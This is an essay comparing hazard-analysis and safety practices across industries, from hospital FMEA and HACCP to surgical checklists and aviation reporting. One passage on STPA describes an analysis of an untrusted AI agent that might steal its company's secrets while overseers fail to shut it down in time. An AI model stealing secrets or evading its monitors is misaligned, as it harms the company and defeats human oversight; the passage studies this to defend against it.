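The US Department of Veterans Affairs designed its own version of failure mode and effect analysis for health care in 2001, which Joseph DeRosier and colleagues described in *Using Health Care Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (2002). Teams rate severity and probability on four-point scales and multiply the two scores. Instead of giving a third score for detection, they answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether an effective safeguard already exists. The method still multiplies rankings, so an uncommon catastrophic failure (4 × 2) scores the same as a frequent moderate one (2 × 4).

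Shebl and colleagues tested the ordinary version at two large teaching hospitals in one English health service trust. In 2009, they recruited 14 people from a mix of professions and split them into two teams. Each team analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that can damage the kidneys if the dose is too high. Working separately, the teams divided the process into similar main steps and each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. The teams scored the failures so differently that they would have tackled different problems first.

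A method ecologists use to count fish gives a rough estimate of how many failures both teams missed. If one person nets, marks and releases 50 fish, and 17 of the 50 that a second person nets carry marks, the pond holds about 50 × 50 ÷ 17, or 147 fish. By the same reasoning, there were about 147 failures to find, and the two teams together found 83. The true total would be higher if both teams tended to notice the same obvious failures.

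The researchers also checked the lists against the trust's incident reports. Of 22 relevant reports from three years, nine described kinds of failure that the teams had not listed. Seven of those nine concerned doses that patients never received, a failure both teams had overlooked although they had thought hard about staff giving these drugs wrongly.

The reports are less useful for judging the scores. The teams expected most of their failures to happen at least monthly, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. But staff report only a small share of what goes wrong, so the teams' estimates may have been more accurate than those in the reports. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which reporting systems caught about 6 per cent of the harmful events found by reviewing patients' records.

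The process mapping worked well. A researcher shadowed pharmacists on the wards for two weeks, and what she saw matched the teams' maps. Shebl and colleagues conclude that it is useful for different professions to map a process together, and that they need not express their concerns as numbers. This was a single study of two teams, but the error in the arithmetic does not depend on which team does it.

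Other hospitals have been happier with FMEA. *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability* describes two units. Staff in one listed 378 possible failures and judged 18 unacceptable, while staff in the other listed 184 and judged 42 unacceptable. They also looked for causes and proposed remedies without feeling that managers blamed them, which is valuable in a hospital, where people often hide mistakes. The study doesn't show that the remedies prevented any harm, or that another team would have judged the same failures unacceptable.

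The scores failed in hospitals because hospital teams lack the failure data that factories have. A car maker can measure how often a brake part breaks, but a hospital team's scores are opinions. Shebl and colleagues judged that collecting real data on every possible failure would be too slow and expensive. Hospital processes also change as new guidelines arrive and junior doctors rotate to other hospitals, so an analysis soon goes out of date. Repeating it is laborious, since a typical hospital FMEA takes about 96 hours of staff time.

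### HAZOP from pipes to data

Engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the 1960s. A team of people goes through a plant's drawings pipe by pipe. For each pipe, they state what the designers intended, then use guidewords such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to imagine departures from this. They ask what could cause each departure, what would follow and what would prevent it.

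FMEA starts from a broken part and works forward to the effects. HAZOP starts from something going wrong in the process and works back to the causes and forward to the effects, so it can also find cases where nothing has broken, such as an operator opening the right valve at the wrong time.

The table applies three guidewords to a pipe that feeds acid into a reactor, and then to a data flow that carries a patient's blood sugar reading from a sensor to an insulin pump.

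| Guideword | Acid pipe, meant to carry 10 litres a minute | Blood sugar reading, meant to arrive every five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No | The tank runs dry and the reaction stalls | No reading arrives, and the pump may carry on at its last rate |
| More | A valve sticks open and the reactor overheats | The reading is too high, and the pump gives too much insulin |
| Reverse | Pressure in the reactor pushes its contents back into the acid tank | No obvious meaning |

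"Reverse" is valuable for the pipe because people easily forget that liquid can flow backwards, and a one-way valve will usually prevent it. For the data flow, the team has to invent a meaning. It might decide that "reverse" means readings arriving in the wrong order, so that the pump treats falling blood sugar as rising and gives insulin to a patient who needs sugar. The guideword helps the team find this serious hazard only if they think of that meaning.

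None of the three words covers a reading that is correct but 20 minutes late, so software engineers changed the list. In 1994, McDermid and Pumfrey proposed a version for software that asks whether data could be missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong. It separates obviously wrong values from plausible ones because a program can automatically reject the obvious ones. The UK Ministry of Defence published an interim standard on HAZOP for programmable electronics in 1996.

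The guidewords were easy to replace. Establishing what the designers intended is harder, and a HAZOP team needs to know this because the method looks for deviations from it. The team can't apply the guideword "more", for example, without knowing how much is right. In a chemical plant, the drawings and data sheets give the intended flow, temperature and pressure for each pipe, because nobody could have ordered the pipe and the pump without those figures.

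A programmer can write and run software without recording what each message should contain. The hazard analysis team then has to infer the intention from the code, which may contain mistakes. If the code accepts a negative blood sugar reading, which is physically impossible, the team may record negative readings as normal.

HAZOP is also based on the assumption that a design is safe when it works as intended. This is usually true of a plant built to a well-tried design, but it is much less certain for a new kind of product, whose intended behaviour may itself be hazardous.

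Machine learning makes it harder still to say what the designers intended. The developers of a pedestrian detector can specify the model's intended inputs and outputs, and a HAZOP team can apply the guidewords to both. But the model turns inputs into outputs using millions of learned numbers whose values nobody chose. The team can therefore examine how the model connects to the rest of the car, but not the model itself.

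### HACCP and the step that kills

Hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP) comes from the US space programme. An astronaut with food poisoning could have endangered a mission, so NASA set strict limits on bacteria in its food. *Happy 50th Birthday to HACCP* (Stier and Sperber, 2009) reports that manufacturers had to test so much of the food to meet those limits that little was left to eat.

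Testing works badly when contamination is rare. If one pack in 1,000 contains dangerous bacteria, the chance that a sample of n packs misses the problem is

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ

If one pack of food in 1,000 is contaminated, a sample of 60 packs misses the contamination 94 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching it, the manufacturer must open about 3,000 packs, which then can't be sold. William Sperber said in Food Safety Magazine's *Advancing the Food Safety Agenda* (2004) that "nothing fails like finished product testing". Sperber was a microbiologist whom the food company Pillsbury hired in 1972 to carry out its first hazard analyses for consumer foods.

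NASA, the US Army and Pillsbury looked for the points in production where contamination could get in or be stopped. They drew partly on FMEA, according to NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone*. The method began with three principles and has had seven since 1992:

- Identify the hazards.
- Find the critical control points, the steps where control is essential.
- Set a limit for each one.
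- Monitor it.
- Decide in advance what to do if it goes outside the limit.
- Check that the whole system works.
- Keep records.

Canned soup shows why this can work so well. Its main hazard is *Clostridium botulinum*, whose spores survive boiling and can produce a deadly toxin inside a sealed can. The critical control point is the pressure cooker that heats the cans. If N₀ spores go in, the number that survive after t minutes is

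N = N₀ × 10^(−t/D)

D is the time needed to kill 90 per cent of the spores, about 0.21 minutes at 121 °C. After 12 times D, or 2.52 minutes, one spore in a trillion survives. The limit is therefore a temperature and a time at the coldest point in the can. Workers monitor it with a thermometer and a clock. If the temperature drops, they hold the batch and heat it again or destroy it. They don't need to know how many spores came in on the vegetables, because the cooker would kill almost any number of them.

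The United States first applied HACCP rules to canned food, in 1973, after canned soup caused fatal botulism. It extended them to meat after a 1993 outbreak in which undercooked hamburgers from the Jack in the Box chain killed four children and made more than 700 people ill. *History, development, and current status of food safety systems worldwide* (Weinroth, Belk and Belk, 2018) cites a US Department of Agriculture estimate that HACCP reduced foodborne illness by 20 per cent in the seven years after it was introduced.

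That would be a great success for a borrowed method, but the figure is uncertain. In NASA's account, Jenny Scott of the Food and Drug Administration said the effect was hard to measure because the authorities were also getting better at detecting outbreaks. Better detection could hide a real improvement. But the 1996 meat rule also required written cleaning procedures and set limits for salmonella, so HACCP may not be the only cause of any improvement.

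### Why HACCP struggles on farms

HACCP's success in factories led consumers and regulators to ask for it "from farm to table". In *HACCP does not work from Farm to Table*, Sperber (2005) argued that most stages of the food chain have no critical control point that could eliminate or control the hazards.

Lettuce, for example, can pick up bacteria in the field from irrigation water, soil, workers' hands, birds or cattle. No later step kills them, because people eat lettuce raw. According to Food Safety Magazine, most processes that could destroy the bacteria would make fresh produce unsellable. Washing usually removes 90 to 99 per cent of the bacteria, which leaves at least 10,000 out of every million. A farmer could still draw up a HACCP plan, choose a limit for the wash water and check it every hour, but meeting that limit would not make the lettuce safe the way the cooker makes the soup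 safe.

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 852/2004* (2004) requires food businesses to use HACCP but exempts farms, on the ground that applying it there was "not yet generally feasible". Farms must follow hygiene rules instead. The regulation also recognises that some other food businesses have no critical control points, and that good hygiene can sometimes replace monitoring them.

Sperber agreed with the usual reply to his argument, that general hygiene programmes fill the gap. These programmes cover such things as clean water, hand-washing, pest control, training and approved suppliers. Sperber, Stevenson and colleagues (1998), in *The Role of Prerequisite Programs in Managing a HACCP System*, called them essential to a successful HACCP plan, although they are not formally part of one. Experts from industry, government and universities wrote "good agricultural practices" for fresh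 produce, which include keeping cattle away from the crop. Sperber objected to calling all this HACCP, since the name implies more control than a farm has.

Stier and Sperber attribute most food safety failures in companies that use HACCP to poor hygiene, such as bad cleaning or equipment that is hard to clean. A factory can heat its food properly and then contaminate it on a dirty conveyor belt. HACCP relied on good hygiene in the industry where it began, but companies that copied only its seven principles left hygiene out.

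The United Nations food standards body, the Codex Alimentarius Commission, states in *General Principles of Food Hygiene* (2022) that HACCP principles can apply from farms through to the final consumer. It also accepts that good hygiene alone is enough for some businesses. Much of the disagreement about using HACCP outside factories is about definitions. Codex defines a control measure as one that prevents or eliminates a hazard or reduces it to an acceptable level, so washing lettuce can count if it reduces contamination enough.

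In *HACCP Is Dead*, an essay for the Institute of Food Technologists, the food scientist Dean Cliver blames this looser definition for ruining the method. The space programme looked for a step that would prevent or eliminate each hazard, and left a food off the menu if it couldn't find an adequate one. Regulators could not ban every food that lacked such a step, so they told companies to find a control point for each hazard, and companies sometimes had to settle for one that only reduced the hazard. Cliver thinks this usually satisfied everyone until the next outbreak.

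The method relied partly on NASA's freedom to refuse a food, which is easy to overlook because it is not in the seven principles. Cliver also shows that people sometimes choose to go without a step that kills pathogens. Radiation could make raw minced beef safe, and US regulators allow it, but Cliver could not buy irradiated beef at his supermarket because activists picket shops that announce plans to sell it.

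Even factories may adopt HACCP only on paper. Sperber said in 2004 that some companies put together a plan "just to say they have one". Weinroth and colleagues report a survey of more than 100 food businesses in Ankara, Turkey, in which only 7 per cent had introduced HACCP and many workers had little interest in food safety programmes. Neither problem depends on whether a process has a step that kills bacteria.

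### Component failures and AI

AI researchers first took an interest in FMEA. In 2020, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, included it in a proposed procedure for companies to audit their own AI systems. Khlaaf judged the method unsuitable for AI because a model's failures are systematic, and also objects that it examines components one at a time. An engineer who checked each part of a program separately would miss a failure that occurs when two parts, each working correctly, change the same stored value at the wrong moment.

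Khlaaf adds that engineers use FMEA for hardware components, as part of a wider analysis of how the whole system behaves, and never meant it to stand alone. She suspects that the name "software FMEA" misled AI researchers, since it usually refers to work on industrial controllers and programmable chips, which are much simpler than most software. In Dolowitz and Marsh's terms, this was an incomplete transfer, because the researchers adopted one tool without the process it belonged to.

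Her argument is stronger against the scores than against the rest of the method. Without failure rates for a model's novel mistakes, an AI team's occurrence scores would be even less reliable than a hospital's. But hospital teams list steps in a process, not parts of a machine, and many of the failures they find are systematic. An AI team could do the same without failure rates. For example, it might write down that the training pictures include few people in wheelchairs, that the detector may therefore miss them, and that a car could then hit someone.

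Ordinary software around a model can also fail in ways that checking each component would catch. Khlaaf cites a coding error that produced a value that was not a number and caused uncontrolled acceleration. For the whole system, she recommends starting from MIL-STD-882E, a US military standard for system safety, together with a description of the conditions in which the AI will operate.

People who build AI systems seem open to these methods. For *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 industry practitioners and asked for their first reactions to FMEA and a newer method called STPA. The researchers concluded that both could give structure to companies' inconsistent work on social and ethical risks, but would be hard to fit into the fast pace of the machine-learning industry. First reactions can show whether people would be willing to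 use a method, but not whether they would find the right hazards with it. The English hospital teams were also willing, but the teams identified different hazards.

### STPA and the control of a system

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the idea that accidents happen when something fails to keep a system within safe limits, whether or not any part has broken. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the method and published a handbook on it with John Thomas in 2018. Engineers have used it for aircraft, cars and railways.

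The analysis has four stages. For the insulin pump, the team first lists the losses it wants to prevent, such as a patient's death, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as dangerously low blood sugar. It then draws a diagram of who or what controls what. The pump controls the patient's blood sugar by giving insulin, the sensor sends back readings, and a nurse can override the pump.

In the third stage, the team takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, lists four ways, which for the command "give insulin" would be:

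- The pump gives no insulin when blood sugar is high.
- It gives insulin when blood sugar is already low.
- It gives insulin too early or too late, for example long before a meal.
- It goes on giving insulin for too long or stops too soon.

STPA calls these unsafe control actions. In the last stage, the team looks for realistic ways each could happen. Suppose a nurse sees a high reading and injects insulin just as the pump responds to the same reading, so the patient receives two doses. The sensor was accurate, the pump worked as programmed, and the nurse acted sensibly on what the screen showed. An FMEA team looking for broken parts would probably miss this. The STPA team would find it by asking how the pump could give insulin to a patient who has already had enough, and could recommend giving the pump and the nurse a record of each other's doses.

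STPA does not depend on failure rates, so it suits software and AI better than scored FMEA does, but it needs an accurate picture of who controls what. That picture is fairly easy to draw for an insulin pump and harder for an AI agent that can write and run its own programs, because the team cannot list in advance everything the agent might do. The team can use broad descriptions such as "runs a program", but it then learns less about which programs would be dangerous.

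Mylius tried the method on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. He analysed a published scenario in which an AI company does research with the help of an agent it does not fully trust. The main loss he considered was the theft of the company's secrets. His diagram included the agent and the software and people watching it, so he could also examine how they might fail. For instance, staff who could shut the agent down might do so too late. He concluded that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss.

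The demonstration is useful, but Mylius did not have a second team study the same scenario in the usual way, so we don't know what that team would have missed. He also worked from a published sketch rather than a company's real system, and he calls for a trial on a real system.

The best evidence he cites for STPA comes from Google, which tried it on the reliability of its online services. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a good result for so little work, but the engineers made this judgment after the incidents had happened, when the causes are much easier to see.

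Mylius answers several objections that AI companies might raise. One is that STPA is slow, and he replies that a team can begin with the worst losses and add others later. Another is that it relies on judgement, but he argues that numbers are no better when a disaster has no precedent. He also suggests that language models could do part of the work, because STPA divides it into small, well-defined tasks, and this would make the analysis cheaper. But if the model doing the analysis resembles the one under study, the two may share blind spots, which would be a common-cause failure in the analysis.

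He proposes a small trial in which one or two people would learn the method in a few weeks, apply it to a single threat, and compare their findings with the hazards the company already knew about. They would also record how much time it took. The company could add the test that Shebl and colleagues applied to FMEA by asking a second team to analyse the same threat without seeing the first team's results.

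## Aviation practices in medicine

Besides hazard analysis, which takes place in meetings, hospitals have borrowed practices that staff use on the job. Three of the best known came from aviation: checklists, teamwork training, and confidential reporting of near misses.

The US Institute of Medicine's 1999 report *To Err Is Human* prompted much of this borrowing. It estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year. *Implementation of Surgical Safety Checklists in Orthopaedic Surgery* describes the report as a catalyst for patient safety movements around the world. Airlines seemed worth learning from because flying had become much safer within a working lifetime, and because surgeons recognised the causes of many crashes, in which experts had forgotten routine steps or juniors had noticed a problem and said too little. But nobody knew how much each practice had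 contributed to the improvement, because engines, radar and navigation equipment had improved over the same decades and no airline had run a trial comparing pilots who used checklists with pilots who didn't.

### The surgical checklist

Pilots took up checklists after 1935, when a prototype Boeing bomber crashed because its crew had not released a lock on the tail controls. The World Health Organization (WHO) produced a 19-item version for surgery, which the team goes through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. Some items concern facts anyone can check, such as whether the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour. Others require the team to talk to each other, as when everyone gives their name and role, and the surgeon says how much blood the patient might lose and what could go wrong.

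Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the share with a major complication fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent. When the results came out, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Jordan and the Philippines already had nationwide programmes, according to Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009).

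Surgical deaths and complications did not fall significantly after hospitals across Ontario, Canada, adopted safety checklists. The province's health ministry planned to publish how often each hospital used one, and the hospitals introduced them between June 2008 and September 2010. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 109,000 operations at 101 hospitals before the change with about 106,000 after it. The death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent.

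The checklist may still have had an effect. If it caused the whole drop of 0.06 percentage points, it saved about 64 lives in three months. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 20 per cent cut in the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise, which excludes anything close to the near-halving of deaths in the eight WHO hospitals.

### Why Ontario saw so little change

Both studies compared patients before and after hospitals introduced the checklist, with no comparison group of hospitals that went without it. Surgery tends to get safer over time, so this design makes any new practice look better than it is. That is a reason to doubt the WHO result, although Haynes and colleagues kept their study to less than a year to limit the problem. It does not explain the Ontario result, because a general improvement would have made the checklist look better there too.

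In the WHO checklist study, researchers recorded six safety measures, including timely antibiotics and a sponge count. At the hospital with the largest improvement, the share of patients who received antibiotics properly rose from 30 to 96 per cent after the checklist was introduced, and the rate of wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent. Antibiotics prevent such infections, so at least part of that improvement is plausible.

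At another of the eight hospitals, staff carried out all six measures for 94 per cent of patients before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. The introductions and briefings may have helped, but the researchers couldn't measure how often teams did them. Staff may have taken more care because they knew about the study, although the overall result held whether or not a researcher was in the theatre. Complications may also have been falling already.

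In the Ontario study, Urbach and colleagues waited three months after each hospital started using the checklist, then counted three months of operations. Teams may need longer than that to learn a new habit, but the results were similar with longer and shorter periods, and the WHO researchers found their large benefit even though they began counting in the first week of use.

Another objection is that hospitals used the checklist reluctantly because the ministry pressured them. In April 2010 alone, 37 of the 101 hospitals began using one. If reluctance were the problem, hospitals that started earlier should have done better than the rest, and they did not. But an early start is a rough measure of enthusiasm, and every hospital knew the ministry was watching.

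It is more likely that some staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. After June 2010, Ontario's hospitals together always reported using the checklist in at least 98 per cent of operations. Lucian Leape, a Harvard patient safety researcher who wrote an editorial to accompany the study, doubted such figures, and The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* (2014) took its headline from his doubts. At a Dutch hospital that made the checklist compulsory, staff fully completed it for only 39 per cent of operations. Nobody observed how surgical teams in Ontario used the checklist, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

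Ontario's patients were also less likely to die than the WHO patients before the checklist was introduced. About 61 per cent went home the same day, and a fifth had eye operations. But this can't fully explain the smaller drop in deaths, because the drop was also much smaller among Ontario patients who stayed in hospital, whose initial risk was slightly higher than that of the WHO patients. Their death rate was 1.71 per cent before the checklist was introduced and 1.58 per cent after.

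Pearl and Bareinboim's method of averaging results by type of site gives a fairer forecast for Ontario than the overall WHO figure. The death rate fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent in the four WHO hospitals in rich countries, and from 2.1 to 1.0 per cent in the other four. On that basis, Ontario's death rate should have fallen by about a third, from 0.71 to 0.47 per cent, rather than by half. It actually fell to 0.65 per cent. The forecast was already uncertain, though, because the fall in the rich countries could have been due to chance (P = 0.18).

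Other studies show a similar difference between rich and poor countries. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Postoperative adverse events inconsistently improved*, a review of 25 studies found that complications fell with checklist use where resources were scarce, but that the checklist did not appear to work in developed countries. This is probably because hospitals in rich countries already took more of the steps on the checklist. For example, all four rich-country hospitals in the WHO study routinely monitored patients' blood oxygen before the study began, but only two of the other four did.

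### Does a fully completed checklist work?

Supporters of the checklist argue that it works when teams use all of it, and that Ontario tested only the introduction of the form, not its full use. Their best evidence comes from a stepped-wedge trial in Norway, reported by Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015). In this design, every group eventually adopts the new practice, but in random order, so groups still waiting serve as a comparison for those that have started. Here the groups were five surgical specialties at two hospitals, which started a few weeks apart.

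Complications fell from 19.9 per cent of operations without the checklist to 11.5 per cent with it. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 per cent, but that difference could be due to chance. The hospitals also worked hard to introduce the checklist. *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization’s Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality*, a later study of one of the two hospitals by Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues, describes how project staff gave advice in the theatres, met the teams two weeks and two months after the start, and put up posters showing how often each part of the checklist was used.

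The figure of 11.5 per cent covers only operations in which the team completed all three parts of the checklist, which can be misleading. Suppose a hospital carries out 900 planned operations, of which 1 per cent end in death, and 100 emergency operations, of which 10 per cent do. It has 19 deaths in 1,000 operations, or 1.9 per cent. The hospital then adopts a checklist that has no effect, and teams complete it for planned operations but skip it in emergencies. The death rate in operations with a completed checklist is 1 per cent, about half the earlier overall rate.

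Surgical teams sometimes skip the WHO safety checklist in emergencies. Auditors at a neurosurgical centre in Nepal found that staff had not filled it in for 38 per cent of emergency operations (*Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*).

The Dutch results look like a case of this selection. After the hospital introduced the checklist, the odds of death were 77 per cent lower than before for patients whose team completed it, and 57 per cent higher for patients whose team did not use it at all. Patients in the second group had no checklist, just like patients before its introduction, so they must have been in more danger to begin with. Across all patients, the odds of death fell by about 15 per cent. The 77 per cent figure that some supporters quote mostly reflects which patients got the checklist.

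There are signs of selection in Norway too. In the period without the checklist, 54.5 per cent of patients at the hospital in the later study received antibiotics before the first cut. Once the checklist was in use, the figure was 68.5 per cent where teams completed all of it, but 46.1 per cent where they used none of it. If the operations where teams skipped the checklist had been typical, their figure should have stayed at about 54.5 per cent.

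Researchers can avoid this selection effect by counting every operation after the checklist's start date, whether or not the team used it. When Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues did this, complications fell by 7.5 percentage points, compared with 8.4 when they counted only operations that used the checklist. Selection therefore accounts for only about a tenth of the reported benefit.

The trial has other weaknesses. Orthopaedic procedures made up a third of the operations without the checklist and more than half of those with it, so the two groups of patients differed. The benefit remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The trial also covered only five specialties in two hospitals, which is few for a randomised trial. In a smaller trial in India, researchers randomly assigned 700 patients to surgery with or without the checklist. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*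 reports that deaths and bleeding fell but the total complication rate did not. The staff knew which patients were in which group, and might have carried habits from one group to the other.

Newer reviews have added studies without settling the matter. In *Safety of surgery*, González Mariño (2024) examined three analyses that pooled earlier results. All three linked the checklist to fewer deaths and complications, but he rated confidence in each of them "critically low". Most of the underlying studies were observational, so the link may exist because better hospitals use checklists more reliably. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* covers 300 studies, but only 38 per cent of them described how teams completed the checklist, so most can't show whether outcomes depend on full use.

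*The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (Qaiser, Noman and colleagues, 2024) includes a more persuasive study from Scotland. Deaths among surgical patients there fell by 36.6 per cent, while deaths among other patients showed no such trend, so a general improvement in hospital care is a less likely explanation. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme that also made other changes to surgery, so the checklist may explain only part of the fall.

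The checklist probably prevents some complications when a hospital puts real work into using it, but the evidence that it prevents deaths in rich countries is weak. The Norwegian project's coaching and posters may matter as much as the list, and an order to use the checklist does not provide them.

### Michigan and its English copy

Intensive care units provide a second test of what a checklist needs around it. Doctors there often run a thin tube called a central line into a large vein, and bacteria can follow it into the blood. Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University led a programme in Michigan to prevent these infections. It asked staff to do five things:

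- Wash their hands.
- Clean the skin with chlorhexidine.
- Cover the patient and themselves fully.
- Avoid the groin, where infection is more likely.
- Remove lines that patients no longer need.

Pronovost and colleagues reported in 2006 that the average infection rate in about 100 units fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of line use within 18 months. Journalists credited a simple checklist with saving lives. England's National Patient Safety Agency ran its own version of the program, called Matching Michigan, from 2009 to 2011.

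English units reached almost the same final rate, but the programme may not have been the reason. Units joined in stages, and Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues point out in *Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013) that units still waiting to join improved as fast as those already taking part. Infections that patients had caught before reaching intensive care were also falling just as fast, though the programme did nothing to prevent them.

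| | Michigan | England |
|---|---|---|
| Infections per 1,000 line-days, start | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| Infections per 1,000 line-days, end | 1.4 | 1.48 |
| Who ran the programme | A university and the state's hospital association | A government agency |
| Instructions on inserting lines | A checklist new to the units | Similar to government policy since 2007 |
| Contact between units | Frequent calls, and workshops every six months | Two training events, and calls that soon stopped |
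| Who reported infections | Infection-control staff from outside the unit | Each unit decided |

The government had been pressing hospitals about infection since 2001, which explains both the improvement in units still waiting to join the English programme and the fall in infections caught elsewhere. The waiting units might instead have improved because they knew what was coming and started early. Nearly all of England's units joined, so news of the methods could easily have spread, but this is a poor explanation for the fall in infections caught elsewhere.

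The English figures are also less certain than they look. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* notes large differences in how units detected, diagnosed and reported infections. A unit that tests fewer blood samples will find fewer infections, even if its patients are no healthier. The Michigan project had asked people from outside the units to report the rates, which made accidental or deliberate undercounting less likely.

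In the 2009 paper *Reality check for checklists*, the sociologist Charles Bosk and his colleagues, including Pronovost, warned against reducing the Michigan programme to a simple checklist. They argued that the list was the easy part. A list can remind a doctor to wash their hands, but it won't persuade a doctor who thinks the rule is unnecessary or reassure a nurse who is afraid to speak up. Michigan's organisers worked on both problems. Hospitals gave nurses permission to stop a doctor who broke the rules, except in an emergency, and units compared their infection rates with those of their neighbours. Over time, staff came to see infections as preventable failures rather than a normal part of intensive care.

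Dixon-Woods and colleagues looked for the same changes in England. They spent about 910 hours watching staff in 19 units, 17 of them in the programme. One of the 17 transformed how it worked, five strengthened what they were already doing, and 11 changed little. Many staff saw the programme as one more government order. A consultant complained that "it was dumped on top of us from above", and some staff suspected officials would use the data to shame them.

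This supports Bosk's account, with two reservations. First, researchers developed the explanation after Michigan had succeeded, when reasons are easy to find, and Dixon-Woods had co-written both that explanation and Bosk's article before she tested the explanation in England. Second, even a perfect social programme would have had less to improve in England, where units began with half of Michigan's infection rate and had known the recommended practices for two years.

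Michigan's result has held up fairly well. A later comparison found that in-hospital deaths fell more in 95 of its hospitals than in 364 others in the region, although deaths within 30 days did not clearly differ. A randomised trial outside Michigan also found that hospitals using the programme cut infections faster than the general trend. England's result is compatible with these findings, and shows that the programme adds little where hospitals have already made most of the improvement in other ways.

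### Crew training

Airlines developed crew resource management (CRM) after accidents in which the crew had the information they needed and failed to use it. In December 1978, the captain of a United Airlines flight circled near Portland, Oregon, while he dealt with a landing-gear problem. Other crew members mentioned the fuel, but not forcefully enough. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. NASA held a workshop on such accidents the next year, and United began training its crews in 1981.

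Crew resource management (CRM) teaches crews how to talk to each other. Before a flight, the captain explains the plan and asks the others to speak up. Anyone who receives an instruction repeats it back, so the speaker can correct a mishearing at once. Junior crew members learn to state a problem more firmly if nobody reacts, perhaps starting with "fuel is getting low" and ending with "we have to land now". Crews practise this in simulators every year and discuss each session afterwards. Captains learn to treat a challenge as help, because a co-pilot who gets shouted at will stay quiet next time.

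Researchers have found that pilots like the training and often behave differently in a simulator afterwards. It has been much harder to show that the training prevents crashes, because crashes are so rare. Deaths and complications in surgery are common enough for researchers to test whether the training reduces them.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs trained theatre staff at its hospitals in practices taken from aviation. Each hospital had two months of preparation, a day of teaching and a year of telephone coaching. Teams began to hold briefings before operations and debriefings after them. Julia Neily and colleagues reported in 2010 that annual surgical deaths fell by 18 per cent at 74 trained hospitals and by 7 per cent at 34 that had not yet had the training. Hospitals that had been in the programme longer also improved more.

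The study by Neily and colleagues is better evidence than a plain before-and-after study because it has a comparison group. But it did not assign hospitals to training at random, and the trained hospitals started with a higher death rate, 17 per 1,000 operations against 15 at the others. Both groups ended at 14. A hospital that has an unusually bad year is likely to do better the next year even if nothing changes, and this alone could make the worse group appear to catch up. Neily and colleagues still found a larger drop in the trained group after matching hospitals with similar characteristics, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

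Antoine Duclos and colleagues published a randomised trial of the same idea in 2016. It covered 31 French hospitals that already used the surgical checklist. Theatre teams at 16 of them received training in CRM and in using the checklist. The share of patients who had a major complication or died fell from 8.8 to 5.5 per cent at those hospitals, and from 7.9 to 5.4 per cent at the 15 without the training. The difference between the two declines could easily be due to chance.

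Complications fell by 37.5 per cent at the French hospitals that received the training and by 32 per cent at those that did not. Without the second group, the training would have looked very successful. The WHO checklist study found a 36 per cent fall across eight hospitals but had no comparison group. Other reforms, better recording or the knowledge that researchers were counting may explain the improvement at the untrained French hospitals, and the same causes could have contributed to the fall in the WHO study.

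The French trial is stronger evidence than the American study on whether training adds anything for hospitals that already have a checklist. Crew training could help even so, because the trial's confidence interval includes a benefit of up to about a third, and the trained teams may have learned too little to change how they worked. Still, Urbach and colleagues had noticed that, apart from the WHO study, the studies that found large benefits had combined a checklist with team training or used a much longer set of checklists. Supporters had hoped that training was what checklists alone lacked, but when researchers assigned it at random, they could not detect a difference.

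### Incident reporting

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a hill as it approached Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had mistaken permission to approach the runway for permission to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and nearly hit the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying in the United States, responded by asking pilots to report such events. Pilots were wary because the FAA could also take away their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the work to NASA, which had no power to punish anyone. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System still works in much the same way.

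A pilot, controller or mechanic who has made or seen a mistake sends NASA an account of it. Analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read the report and may call the sender. They tear off the part of the form with the sender's name, return it as a receipt, and remove other details that could identify anyone. If the danger is urgent, they alert the FAA or the manufacturer. They also publish a monthly newsletter and a database that anyone can search.

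If the FAA later finds that a pilot with a receipt broke a rule, it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence, provided that the pilot sent the report within ten days, did not break the rule on purpose, and has had no other violation in the past five years. This gives a pilot who strays into the wrong airspace by mistake a selfish reason to report it. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, such as flying drunk.

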